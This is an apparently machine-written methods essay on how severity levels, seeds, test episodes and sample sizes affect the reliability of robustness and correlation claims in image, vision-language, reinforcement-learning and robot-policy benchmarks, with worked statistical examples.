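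A steep fall in accuracy does not by itself weaken a correlation, because the models can fall together and keep their order. The paper lists nine methods for each architecture, and their accuracies at different levels correlate as follows:

| Levels compared | Small network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The ranking of the methods at level 4 was therefore still a good predictor of their ranking at level 6, although the correlation weakens as the levels get further apart. Individual networks may change rank more often than these averages of three networks. Li and colleagues found that the best networks under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise. Changing the architecture may also affect the ranking more than changing the level. At level 4, the methods' accuracies with the small network and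 with ResNet-50 correlate at −0.52, though the 95% interval for nine methods (−0.88 to 0.22) includes zero.

Li and colleagues also asked whether robustness to strong disturbances guarantees robustness to milder ones. They added images disturbed at one severity level to the clean training images and averaged the results of 20 networks. Robustness to strong noise did guarantee robustness to milder noise. Training on strongly rotated digits did not guarantee robustness at smaller angles, and at the smallest angles these networks could do worse than networks trained on upright digits alone. For their third dataset, they darkened small photographs and added noise to imitate poor light. Training at level 5 protected networks against milder levels, but training at level 10 made them worse at milder levels and even on clean photographs.

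### Comparing attacks of different sizes

The range of strengths matters just as much for adversarial attacks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks to resist one type of attack and tested them against others. They used five types at six or seven sizes each, with each size double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks. Three types limit the change to pixel values: L∞ limits the largest change, L2 the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L1 the sum of absolute changes. Of the other two, one alters the image's JPEG coefficients and the other bends the image elastically.

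Whether training against one attack appears to help against another depends on the attack sizes tested. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately narrowing the ranges of sizes so that they differed in strength, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges. They propose two rules for a fair range. At the smallest size, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network. At the largest, the attack should greatly reduce accuracy even after such training, or alter the images enough to confuse people.

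These rules fix the ends of the range but not the spacing, and strength may grow with size differently for each attack. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however the sizes were spaced. For example, they found that training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against every other type, a pattern they could not have found by testing a single size.

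### Floors and ceilings

A test can hardly separate models if they all classify nearly every image correctly (a ceiling) or nearly every image wrongly (a floor). A logistic curve makes the effect easy to calculate:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2(s − m)))

Here s is the severity, m is the midpoint at which accuracy is 50%, and 2 is the slope. Suppose that different seeds shift the midpoint with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each network faces 100 test images. If the average accuracy is p, a small shift in the midpoint changes accuracy by 2p(1 − p) times that shift. The true scores therefore have a standard deviation of 0.6p(1 − p), while the noise from 100 images has a variance of p(1 − p)/100. The reliability simplifies to:

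reliability = 36p(1 − p) ÷ [1 + 36p(1 − p)]

At the midpoint, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the reliability is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90. Two units below it, accuracy is 98.2%, p(1 − p) is 0.0177 and the reliability is 0.39. The last column of the table assumes that noise and fog both follow this curve, that their midpoints correlate at 0.8 across seeds, and that the two tests have independent errors.

| Severity relative to the midpoint | Accuracy | True standard deviation between seeds | Reliability | Expected correlation |
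|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 1.1 points | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 88% | 6.3 points | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 points | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| +1 | 12% | 6.3 points | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| +2 | 2% | 1.1 points | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Although the networks and the true relationship are the same in every row, a study with mild disturbances would find a weak correlation and a study with moderate disturbances would find a strong one. If the noise test were at its midpoint and the fog test were two units below its midpoint, the expected correlation would be 0.47. Raising the reliability at −2 to 0.90 would take about 1,400 images instead of 100.

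The calculation treats the curve as straight over the range of the seeds. An exact calculation gives a reliability of 0.47 instead of 0.39 at −2, so the loss is slightly smaller but still large. The peak near 50% also matches the certified scores on MNIST, which varied most there.

Floor effects weaken a correlation more than ceiling effects when a model can guess. With ten classes, a network that recognises nothing still gets about 10% right. If the accuracy curve falls to 10% instead of zero, the reliability two units above the midpoint is only 0.08, because lucky guesses add noise without helping to distinguish the networks.

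The digit experiments contain likely examples of ceilings. ResNet-50s trained ordinarily and those trained with SD differed by 0.4 points at level 4 but by 22 points at level 6. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, to the digits. On clean digits, it matched networks trained from scratch, but the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind at the first noise level.

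Ceilings can also hide transfer between attacks. Suppose that training against one attack moves the midpoint for another from size 4 to size 5. At size 4.5, accuracy rises from 27% to 73%. At size 2, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and researchers who tested no larger sizes would conclude that the training hardly helped.

### Is a higher level always harder?

A severity grid is easiest to interpret if each level is harder than the last. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) checked this in *VLM-RobustBench* for 11 models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark has 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity and seven that are either on or off, such as a vertical flip, for 133 settings in total. The main averages cover nine models. The questions come from MMBench, where answers depend heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning in academic subjects.

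Levels with the same name were far from equally hard. On MMBench, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while cutting brightness to a tenth, the high setting, lowered it by only 1.6. The order sometimes failed within one corruption as well:

| Accuracy drop on MMBench, in points | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, three Qwen models | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
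| Glass blur, three InternVL models | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Upsampling, three Qwen models | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 |
| JPEG compression, three Qwen models | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The reversal may occur because glass blur both displaces pixels and smooths the image. The paper lists only the width of the smoothing as changing between levels. If the displacement stays the same, more smoothing may hide some of the jagged edges that the displacement creates.

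Saxena and colleagues report that, across all models and graded corruptions, the drop did not grow with severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and drop averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. With three levels and no ties, each rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Saxena and colleagues write that ties do not count as violations, but their description of the table implies that they do. This inconsistency matters for corruptions that hardly affect the models.

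They argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance, because each image always receives the same random disturbance. But fixing the random draws does not remove sampling error, as with ImageNet-C's published files. The questions are also a limited sample, with 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro sample may be even smaller, because all of its listed accuracies are possible with 324 questions, while some, such as 37.3% and 40.7%, are impossible with 532.

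The paper's counts of changed answers allow a rough estimate of how often the levels would be out of order by chance. On MMMU-Pro, low-severity corruption turned 2.2% of answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. With 532 questions, this gives a drop in accuracy a standard error of about 0.9 points, while the average drops at the three levels were 0.42, 0.89 and 1.65 points. If every corruption followed these averages and errors at the three levels were independent, about 60% of cases would be out of order by chance. The real share due to chance is probably lower, because the same questions appear at every level, but the 56.1% is still weak evidence that the levels are in the wrong order.

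The same calculation for MMBench gives about 13%, well below the observed 30.2%. Chance may account for more than 13%, since many corruptions on MMBench have drops near zero at every level. Glass blur is a convincing exception, with a clear decline in both model families.

MMMU-Pro also has a high floor. Its average accuracy was 36% with the images and 24% without them, so even removing the images lowered accuracy by only 12 points, compared with 47 on MMBench. Corruptions can therefore differ only slightly in how much they lower accuracy, whatever their severity.

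Even where higher severity clearly increases difficulty, models may rank differently at low and high severity. Across the nine models, the drops from upsampling at low and high severity correlate at only 0.46. The 95% interval is −0.30 to 0.86, so nine models are too few to show whether the ranking at low severity holds at high severity.

### Ways to set the levels

Researchers can choose levels by several rules, which give different meanings to "the same severity".

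| Rule | What two disturbances share at the same level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Their position in the list | Many levels may lie at a floor or ceiling |
| Matched accuracy loss | Difficulty for a reference model | The levels depend on that model |
| Matched physical size | A measurable amount | Many disturbances have no common unit |
| Matched perceptual size | How damaged the image looks to people | Models may find it much easier or harder |

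Fixed steps are simple to report, but their spacing determines which strengths the grid covers well. Li and colleagues use equal steps, which spread the tests evenly over the range. Kang and colleagues double the size at each step, which puts half of the sizes in roughly the lowest eighth of the range.

Matching severity levels by accuracy loss works best for correlations because it gives the tests similar reliability. For instance, a laboratory could choose the noise and fog levels at which a reference network loses 20 points. It should then leave that network out of the correlation, since both of its losses are 20 points by design. The laboratory could instead find the noise level and the fog level at which each model loses 20 points, and correlate these thresholds. This avoids floor and ceiling effects for every model, but it requires tests at several levels close to each threshold and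 accuracy that falls steadily with severity.

Physical units are better for questions about practical use, such as whether a classifier still works when a camera tilts by 10°. They also suit robots, whose severity scales the next section covers. Perceptual matching is useful if the standard is what people can still recognise. However, the brightness result in VLM-RobustBench shows that a picture can look badly damaged to people but still be easy for a model.

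Where the grid starts and ends also matters. *SwordBench* leaves out ImageNet-C's top level because the damage often hides the object. That suits a benchmark for steering methods, which try to undo the effect of a corruption. But Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's accuracy only from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4, so without level 5 the grid has only one level at which shot noise clearly reduces accuracy. Kang and colleagues' rule, by contrast, allows a range to extend until people are confused. A study that ranks models could report the top level separately, since models may still differ there.

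### What an average over levels can hide

Suppose that two models have these accuracies, in percent:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 54 |
| Model B | 75 | 68 | 55 | 42 | 30 | 54 |

The curves of A and B cross between levels 3 and 4. A is 15 points better at level 1 and B is 20 points better at level 5, but their averages over all levels are equal. Without level 5, A has the higher average, 65 to 60, and without level 1, B does, 49 to 45. Li and colleagues found such a crossing on rotated digits, where pre-trained models did slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones.

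Crossing curves can also make a correlation disappear. In the next example, five models have fog accuracies of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%.

| Noise test | Accuracies of the same five models (%) | Correlation with fog |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 81, 83, 84, 88, 90 | 0.98 |
| Severe noise | 40, 36, 36, 31, 31 | −0.95 |
| Average of both | 60.5, 59.5, 60, 59.5, 60.5 | 0.00 |

The models that are best under fog are also the best under mild noise, but they are the worst under severe noise. If a paper reported only the average across severity levels, noise and fog robustness would appear unrelated. ImageNet-C's corruption error also adds up the errors at five severity levels, and Li and colleagues criticise scores of this kind because they can hide such patterns.

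An average works well if the curves do not cross. In the logistic example, averaging over all five levels with 100 fresh images at each gives a reliability of 0.95. But even with equal weights, the average mostly reflects the middle of the grid, because a typical shift in the midpoint changes accuracy by 15 points at the middle level and by 1 point at the outer levels. Reporting the correlation at each level as well as for the average would show whether the correlation depends on severity.

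### How much of the grid the draws cover

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and five levels make 75 cells. Suppose that the laboratory with 30 evaluations per network picks a cell at random for each one, with replacement. The expected number of different cells is:

75 × [1 − (74/75)³⁰] = 24.9

About 50 cells therefore remain untested, and on average about two of the 15 corruptions do not appear at any level. Testing all 75 cells this way would take about 368 draws on average.

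A stratified design spreads the 30 evaluations deliberately, for example by testing each corruption at two levels and each level with six corruptions. A complete design tests every cell. To compare the designs, suppose a network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across the cells, and that differences between corruptions and between levels explain 80% of the variance. The table gives the error in a network's average accuracy due only to the choice of cells.

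| Design | Evaluations | Different cells | Standard error from the choice of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with replacement | 30 | About 25 | 3.7 points |
| Stratified | 30 | 30 | 1.5 points |
| Complete | 75 | 75 | 0 |

If true averages vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each network is tested on its own random cells, the error from the choice of cells alone reduces the reliability to 0.23. If the cells are chosen by stratified sampling, the reliability is 0.65. Testing every network on the same cells, as in a crossed design, removes most of this error from comparisons between networks, but the results then depend on which cells were chosen.

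A complete design of 75 evaluations with 28 photographs each uses 2,100 photographs, the same number as 30 evaluations with 70 each. Its average over the grid contains no error from the choice of cells. But single cells have a standard error of up to 9 points, so this design is unsuitable for claims about one corruption at one level.

Neighbouring levels are not independent replicates. They test the same network with the same kind of disturbance, and usually on the same photographs, so a network that does unusually well at level 3 will probably do well at level 4 too. In the digit experiments, scores one level apart correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 across methods. If k levels all correlate at ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as this number of independent tests:

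k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five severity levels whose results correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent measurements per network, from 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.9). Testing more levels shows the shape of a network's curve and where it crosses another network's curve, but it adds almost nothing to the sample size for a correlation across networks.

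## Control agents and robot policies: few trainings, many test episodes

A control agent chooses actions step by step, for example how far to turn each joint of a simulated robot. Most of the agents below learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that actions followed by a high numerical reward become more likely. Researchers test the agent over many episodes, or complete attempts at a task. Running another episode usually takes far less computation than training another agent, so studies often combine hundreds of episodes with a handful of training runs.

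### Twenty trainings in eight environments

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that must earn reward while keeping a quantity such as time spent in hazard zones below a limit. Its eight simulated tasks include steering around obstacles and walking under a low ceiling. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, and its peak speed is 25 to 180 times that of an established benchmark. This speed made it practical to train eight methods 20 times each on every task, or 1,280 trainings in all.

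They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each method's mean final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that mean. Averaged over methods, tasks, and both reward and cost, this half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

The usual formula for the half-width is t × s ÷ √n, where n is the number of trainings, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that accounts for s being an estimate. With two trainings, s depends only on the difference between the two scores, so t is very large. The fourth column of the table assumes normally distributed scores with a true standard deviation of 19% of the mean, chosen to match the result for five seeds. It also accounts for s tending to be too low in small samples.

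| Trainings | t | t ÷ √n | Expected half-width | Average in CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 136% | About 90% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 42% | 40% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 13% | |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 9% | |

Going from two trainings to three reduces 1 ÷ √n by only 18% but reduces t by two thirds. The steep early fall in the half-width therefore comes mostly from t, the penalty for not knowing the standard deviation. The formula fits the averages for three and five seeds well but overestimates the average for two seeds, which is erratic. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with some feet off the ground, the half-width with two seeds was 382%. If the two-seed average of 90% includes that value, the other seven tasks average only 48%.

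Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. That is a reasonable rule for estimating a mean, although going from five seeds to 20 should still more than halve the interval. The rule works poorly for correlations because, as in the five-run example, a correlation between reward and cost over five seeds would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant, whereas 0.44 would be enough with 20.

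### When a few trainings happen to agree

On two of the eight tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. This happened because the first three trainings gave similar results by chance, while the next 17 varied more. A researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have detected this from the interval alone.

With normally distributed scores, this should happen in only about 3% of cases for one method and one score. It should be rarer still for a task's figure, which averages 16 such intervals (reward and cost for each of eight methods). That it happened on two of the eight tasks suggests that the scores were not normally distributed. Occasional failed trainings are a likely reason. Tomilin and colleagues report that agents sometimes fail to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks, where the half-width remains about 30% even with 20 seeds.

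Suppose a method scores about 100 in four trainings out of five, with a standard deviation of 3, and zero in the fifth. Its true mean is 80. The chance that three trainings include no failure is 51% (0.8³), and the interval is then typically about 93 to 107, which looks precise but excludes the true mean. With 20 trainings, at least one failure is almost certain, and the interval's half-width grows to about 19 points.

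In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds per Atari game and tested each agent over 100 games. Scores varied so much within and between seeds that the researchers recommended reporting whole distributions instead of averages.

### Significant in every run, with opposite signs

A narrow interval over test cases can still provide little information about a training method. Mendi and Bent (2026) give an example in *Why2Speak*, using a language model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides, and Mendi and Bent wanted to know how much the decision depends on the content of that reasoning.

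They either cut the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with neutral filler text of matched length. In the original model, the cut changed 27.7% of decisions and the filler changed 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap indicates that the content of the retained half helps preserve the original decisions.

They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using three seeds for each of two objectives. The accuracy objective rewarded only correct decisions, and the faithfulness objective added a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

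| Objective | Dependence gap in the three runs | Mean | 95% interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 | 0.029 | −0.20 to 0.26 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

All six gaps were individually significant, with p-values of 0.02 or less. Yet under the accuracy objective, the second run had a negative gap and the other two had positive ones. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each run, so the second run's interval would be roughly −0.11 to −0.03 and the third's 0.07 to 0.15. Each interval describes one trained model fairly well but leaves out the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.09. More test conversations would have narrowed both intervals and made the disagreement between the runs clearer.

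Of the nine ways to pair one accuracy run with one faithfulness run, six favour the faithfulness objective, two favour the accuracy objective and one is a tie, so a laboratory that trained one model per objective could have reached any of these three results. The difference between the two means is 0.056, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.21. The faithfulness runs vary less, but with three runs per objective the difference in spread is not significant (p = 0.13). Mendi and Bent therefore recommend treating the training run, not the test item, as the unit of inference when comparing objectives.

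### Six disturbances, alone and together

Studies of robot policies often involve no training. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Because training one can be expensive, researchers usually download a checkpoint, the saved weights from one training run, and test it many times.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, asked whether a policy's success under single disturbances predicts its success under combined ones. They used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as picking up a bottle and putting it in a basket. Their six disturbances affect the camera's position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the execution of movements and the wording of the instruction.

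For each task, they randomly chose ten starting states. Each disturbance has ten presets at each of three severity levels, and each starting state is always matched with the preset of the same number. This gives 400 configurations per level. Each policy attempted every configuration seven times, once under each of the six disturbances alone and once under all six together. The evaluation is paired, with the same starting state and the same strength of each disturbance in the single and combined tests, so an easier start cannot explain a difference between them.

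Their severity scale starts from measurable changes. For the five disturbances other than language, they divide each parameter's change Δpᵢ by a fixed scale σᵢ and combine the results:

r = √[Σ(Δpᵢ ÷ σᵢ)²]

Levels 1, 2 and 3 have r = 2, 4 and 8, respectively. For the camera's horizontal angle, σ is 3.48°, so a level-3 preset that changed nothing else would rotate the camera by about 28°. The ten presets at each level have the same r but change the parameters in different proportions.

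The levels are ordered within each disturbance but not comparable between disturbances, because their scales were set differently. The starting-pose scale is based on the distances between LIBERO's own starting positions, and the movement scale is based on the size of the resulting tracking error. For language, level 3 rewrites the instruction more thoroughly than level 2. At level 3, the policy UniVLA succeeded in 88.8% of episodes with changed lighting but in 3.8% with a changed camera, so a correlation between its level-3 scores would compare a fairly easy test with one where its success rate is near zero.

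CRAX has a similar limitation. It has three difficulty levels, and raising the difficulty adds hazards in one task but lowers the ceiling in another. At level 1, even an agent that ignores cost stays within the limit in two of the eight tasks.

### Comparing joint success with independence

The following example has two disturbances and 100 configurations. A policy succeeds in 80 configurations with a changed camera and in 75 with changed lighting:

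| | Succeeds with changed lighting | Fails with changed lighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with changed camera | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Fails with changed camera | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If failures under the two disturbances were independent, the policy would pass both single tests in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of configurations. It passes both in 70%, because the failures tend to occur in the same configurations.

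Now suppose that the policy faces both disturbances at once and succeeds in 65 configurations. These are 58 of the 70 where it passed both single tests and 7 of the other 30. The difference from the independence prediction then has two parts:

65 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (65 − 70) = 10 − 5

The first part, 10 points, measures how far the single failures overlap. The second, −5 points, measures the net effect of combining the disturbances. Sawada and Kasahara further distinguish 12 emergent failures, configurations that the policy fails only when the disturbances are combined, from seven compensated successes, which it passes in combination despite failing at least one single test. Combining the disturbances therefore changed 19 outcomes, for a net loss of five successes. Someone who saw only the success rates, 65% against a predicted 60%, might conclude that the combination was harmless.

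Similar cancellation occurs in the real data. For the policy OpenVLA-OFT at level 2, 13.5% of configurations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. Although more than a quarter of the outcomes changed, the net effect was 0.25 points (95% interval −6.0 to 6.5).

### How much of the change is chance?

A policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, so changed outcomes alone do not show that disturbances interact. VLA-JEPA, whose decisions are partly random, passed all six single tests in 88% of configurations at level 1 and the combined test in 87%. If the two results were independent, they would differ in 0.88 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 0.87 = 22% of configurations. They differed in 18.5%.

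This also changes the meaning of one of the study's main examples. Sawada and Kasahara point out that 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures in the combined test occurred in configurations where it had passed all the single tests. But it had passed them all in 88% of configurations, so if failures were scattered at random, about 88% of them would have occurred there. The lower observed figure indicates that single tests do predict combined failures, though only weakly.

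To check for randomness, they repeated all the disturbed episodes for the three policies with random elements. The shares of emergent failures and compensated successes changed by less than three points, but purely random failures would also have stable shares over 400 configurations. A better check would use the same repeated episodes to count how often the combined test gives different results for the same configuration. Only disagreement beyond that rate would be evidence of an interaction.

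The net effect was less stable. For the policy π0.5 at level 2, it was −7.0 points in the first evaluation, with an interval that excluded zero, and −3.0 points in the second.

Their confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples the 40 tasks, because configurations from the same task tend to have similar results. For OpenVLA-OFT at level 2, the half-width is about 6.3 points, compared with 5.1 if the 400 configurations were independent. But every resample keeps the same ten presets, so the intervals leave out the error from testing only those ten. If a policy's success rate varies between presets with a standard deviation of 10 points, this contributes a standard error of 10 ÷ √10 = 3.2 points to its average, which adding more tasks would not reduce. Resampling tasks and presets separately would include this error in the intervals, as the two-way bootstrap does for training runs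 and test draws.

### Failures of one policy and scores of many

In the worked example, failures under the changed camera and the changed lighting have a correlation of:

(0.70 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.58

This correlation is calculated over configurations for a single policy, so it shows that configurations that are hard with a changed camera tend to be hard with changed lighting too. It does not show whether policies that cope better with camera changes also cope better with lighting changes, which is what a claim about robustness structure usually means.

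The second question requires several policies, and its answer can have the opposite sign from the first, as with draws and run averages in the design with five trainings. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 70 and 60% of configurations with a changed camera, and in 75, 80 and 85% with changed lighting. The two success rates then correlate at −1 across policies, however much failures overlap within each policy.

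Failures can also overlap because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that, under either disturbance, a policy succeeds in 95% of episodes on half the tasks and 55% on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 75% under each. Even if failures are independent within each task, the policy passes both tests in (0.95² + 0.55²) ÷ 2 = 60% of configurations, rather than the 0.75² = 56% predicted from the overall rates. Sawada and Kasahara found more overlap than independence predicts in five of their six policies at every level, for example 4.6 points more for OpenVLA-OFT at level 1. Unequal task difficulty could account for some or all of this excess.

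Their main comparison contains 62,400 episodes but only six policies. A correlation of 0.8 across six independent policies has a 95% Fisher interval of −0.03 to 0.98.

### Does FastWAM's reversal exceed sampling error?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares 17 robot policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four suites. Of its 42 disturbances, 22 are static (present from the start) and 20 are runtime (occurring while the robot is working). Without disturbances, the policy FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of episodes and π0.5 in 93.3%. Under runtime disturbances, π0.5 did better, succeeding in 73.8% of episodes compared with 70.1% for FastWAM. The paper cites this as evidence that success under normal conditions does not necessarily predict robustness.

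The number of episodes partly determines whether the reversal exceeds sampling error. Most success rates in the detailed results are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 episodes for each combination of suite and disturbance, or 30 per task. Some of FastWAM's rates suggest 100 or more. With 60 per combination, each policy's runtime average is based on 20 × 4 × 60 = 4,800 episodes, and its normal success rate on 240.

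FastWAM's lead of 4.5 points under normal conditions then has a standard error of about 1.9 points and an interval of 0.8 to 8.2. The interval for π0.5's lead of 3.7 points under runtime disturbances depends on what counts as a fresh sample:

| Fresh sample of | 95% interval for π0.5's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Episodes, with the same tasks and disturbances | 2.4 to 4.9 |
| Combinations of suite and disturbance (80) | −1.7 to 9.1 |
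| Suites (4) | −16 to 24 |

The first interval excludes zero, so the reversal is probably real for these two checkpoints on these eight tasks and 20 disturbances. The other two intervals include zero. π0.5 led by 10.0 points in the Goal suite, 2.6 in Object and 15.6 in Spatial, but trailed by 13.3 in LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer. Another choice of tasks could easily have produced a different order.

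Most of π0.5's lead over FastWAM comes from one disturbance. When the container or surface that should receive an object moved during the task, π0.5 succeeded in 78% of episodes and FastWAM in 16%. This 62-point difference contributes 3.1 of the 3.7 points in the average lead. Across the other 19 disturbances, π0.5 leads by only 0.6 points, about one standard error, and each policy led on ten of the full 20. π0.5 is clearly better at following a moved target, but that is a much narrower claim than being more robust to runtime disturbances in general. π0.5 also led under static disturbances, by 66.7% to 55.9%, which makes some general advantage more plausible.

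The reversal is also an exception to the overall pattern. Across all 17 policies, success rates under normal conditions and under runtime disturbances correlate at 0.94 (interval 0.84 to 0.98). The correlation falls to 0.79 (interval 0.46 to 0.93) without two weak policies, whose normal success rates are below 65%. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate, because four of the 17 policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Even so, normal success is a useful guide to the ranking of these policies, and one reversed pair does not contradict that.

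Success rates under static and runtime disturbances correlate at 0.95. Controlling for normal success lowers the correlation to 0.75 (0.41 to 0.91). The correlation could suggest general robustness, but the two tests also use the same eight tasks, so a policy that happens to suit those tasks will do well on both.

Shared tasks may also explain an unexpectedly low success rate under combined disturbances. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of episodes when the object and the opening it had to fit into changed together, and in 92.5% when an object's appearance changed. If these effects were independent, π0.5 would succeed in 65% of episodes that combined them, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies tested on the combination scored between 9 and 13%.

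*LIBERO-Pro2.0* interprets such results as a collapse of robustness when several assumptions fail at once. But 12.5% is exactly one task in eight, and five different policies had nearly the same score. Perhaps the combination made seven of the tasks almost impossible for any policy. Success rates for each task would help distinguish a weakness in the policies from a fault in the test, but more episodes of the same kind would not.

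### What episodes on one checkpoint can establish

Many episodes can show how often a particular checkpoint succeeds under the tested conditions, which of two disturbances harms it more, and whether it beats another checkpoint on the same tasks. These are the relevant questions for someone about to install that checkpoint in a robot. Paired episodes are especially useful because they also show when a disturbance changes the outcome.

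Test episodes from one checkpoint cannot establish what the training method would produce next time. Suppose the runtime averages of FastWAM and π0.5 each vary across retrainings with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one checkpoint of each then has a standard error of √(2σ² + 0.64²), where 0.64 points is the error from the episodes. For a lead of 3.7 points to be significant evidence about the methods, σ would have to be below about 1.3 points. Unlimited episodes would raise this limit only to 1.33.

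Whether σ is that small is unknown. The four versions of OpenVLA-OFT give a rough indication, although they differ in training data or camera inputs and are not repeated trainings of one recipe. Their runtime averages lie between 61.9 and 64.6%, which suggests that averages over many disturbances may be fairly stable. Results for a single disturbance can differ much more between versions. When irrelevant objects moved during tasks in the Goal suite, the version trained separately for each suite succeeded in 85% of episodes and the jointly trained version in 8%. Each was tested on 60 episodes, so chance variation between episodes cannot explain the difference. A correlation between two single disturbances could therefore depend heavily on which version a study used.

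A released checkpoint may also be unrepresentative of its method. Sawada and Kasahara measured a success rate of 76.4% for SmolVLA without disturbances, while its developers had published 87.3%. With 2,000 episodes, the standard error is only about one percentage point, so chance in testing does not explain the gap. The released checkpoint had received one eighth of the training samples behind the published result, so its success rate is a misleading measure of the method.

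Training with more seeds does not correct for poorly chosen settings. In CRAX, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 on Point Push when a setting that limits the size of each training update was 0.3, and about 81 when it was lowered to 0.1. The change moved them ahead of FOCOPS, one of the two strongest methods in the main comparison. Twenty trainings with the original setting would have measured these methods precisely and still ranked them below FOCOPS. A claim about a method therefore requires a fair search for its settings as well as several trainings. Several trainings alone are enough for a claim about a recipe, meaning a method with its settings fixed.
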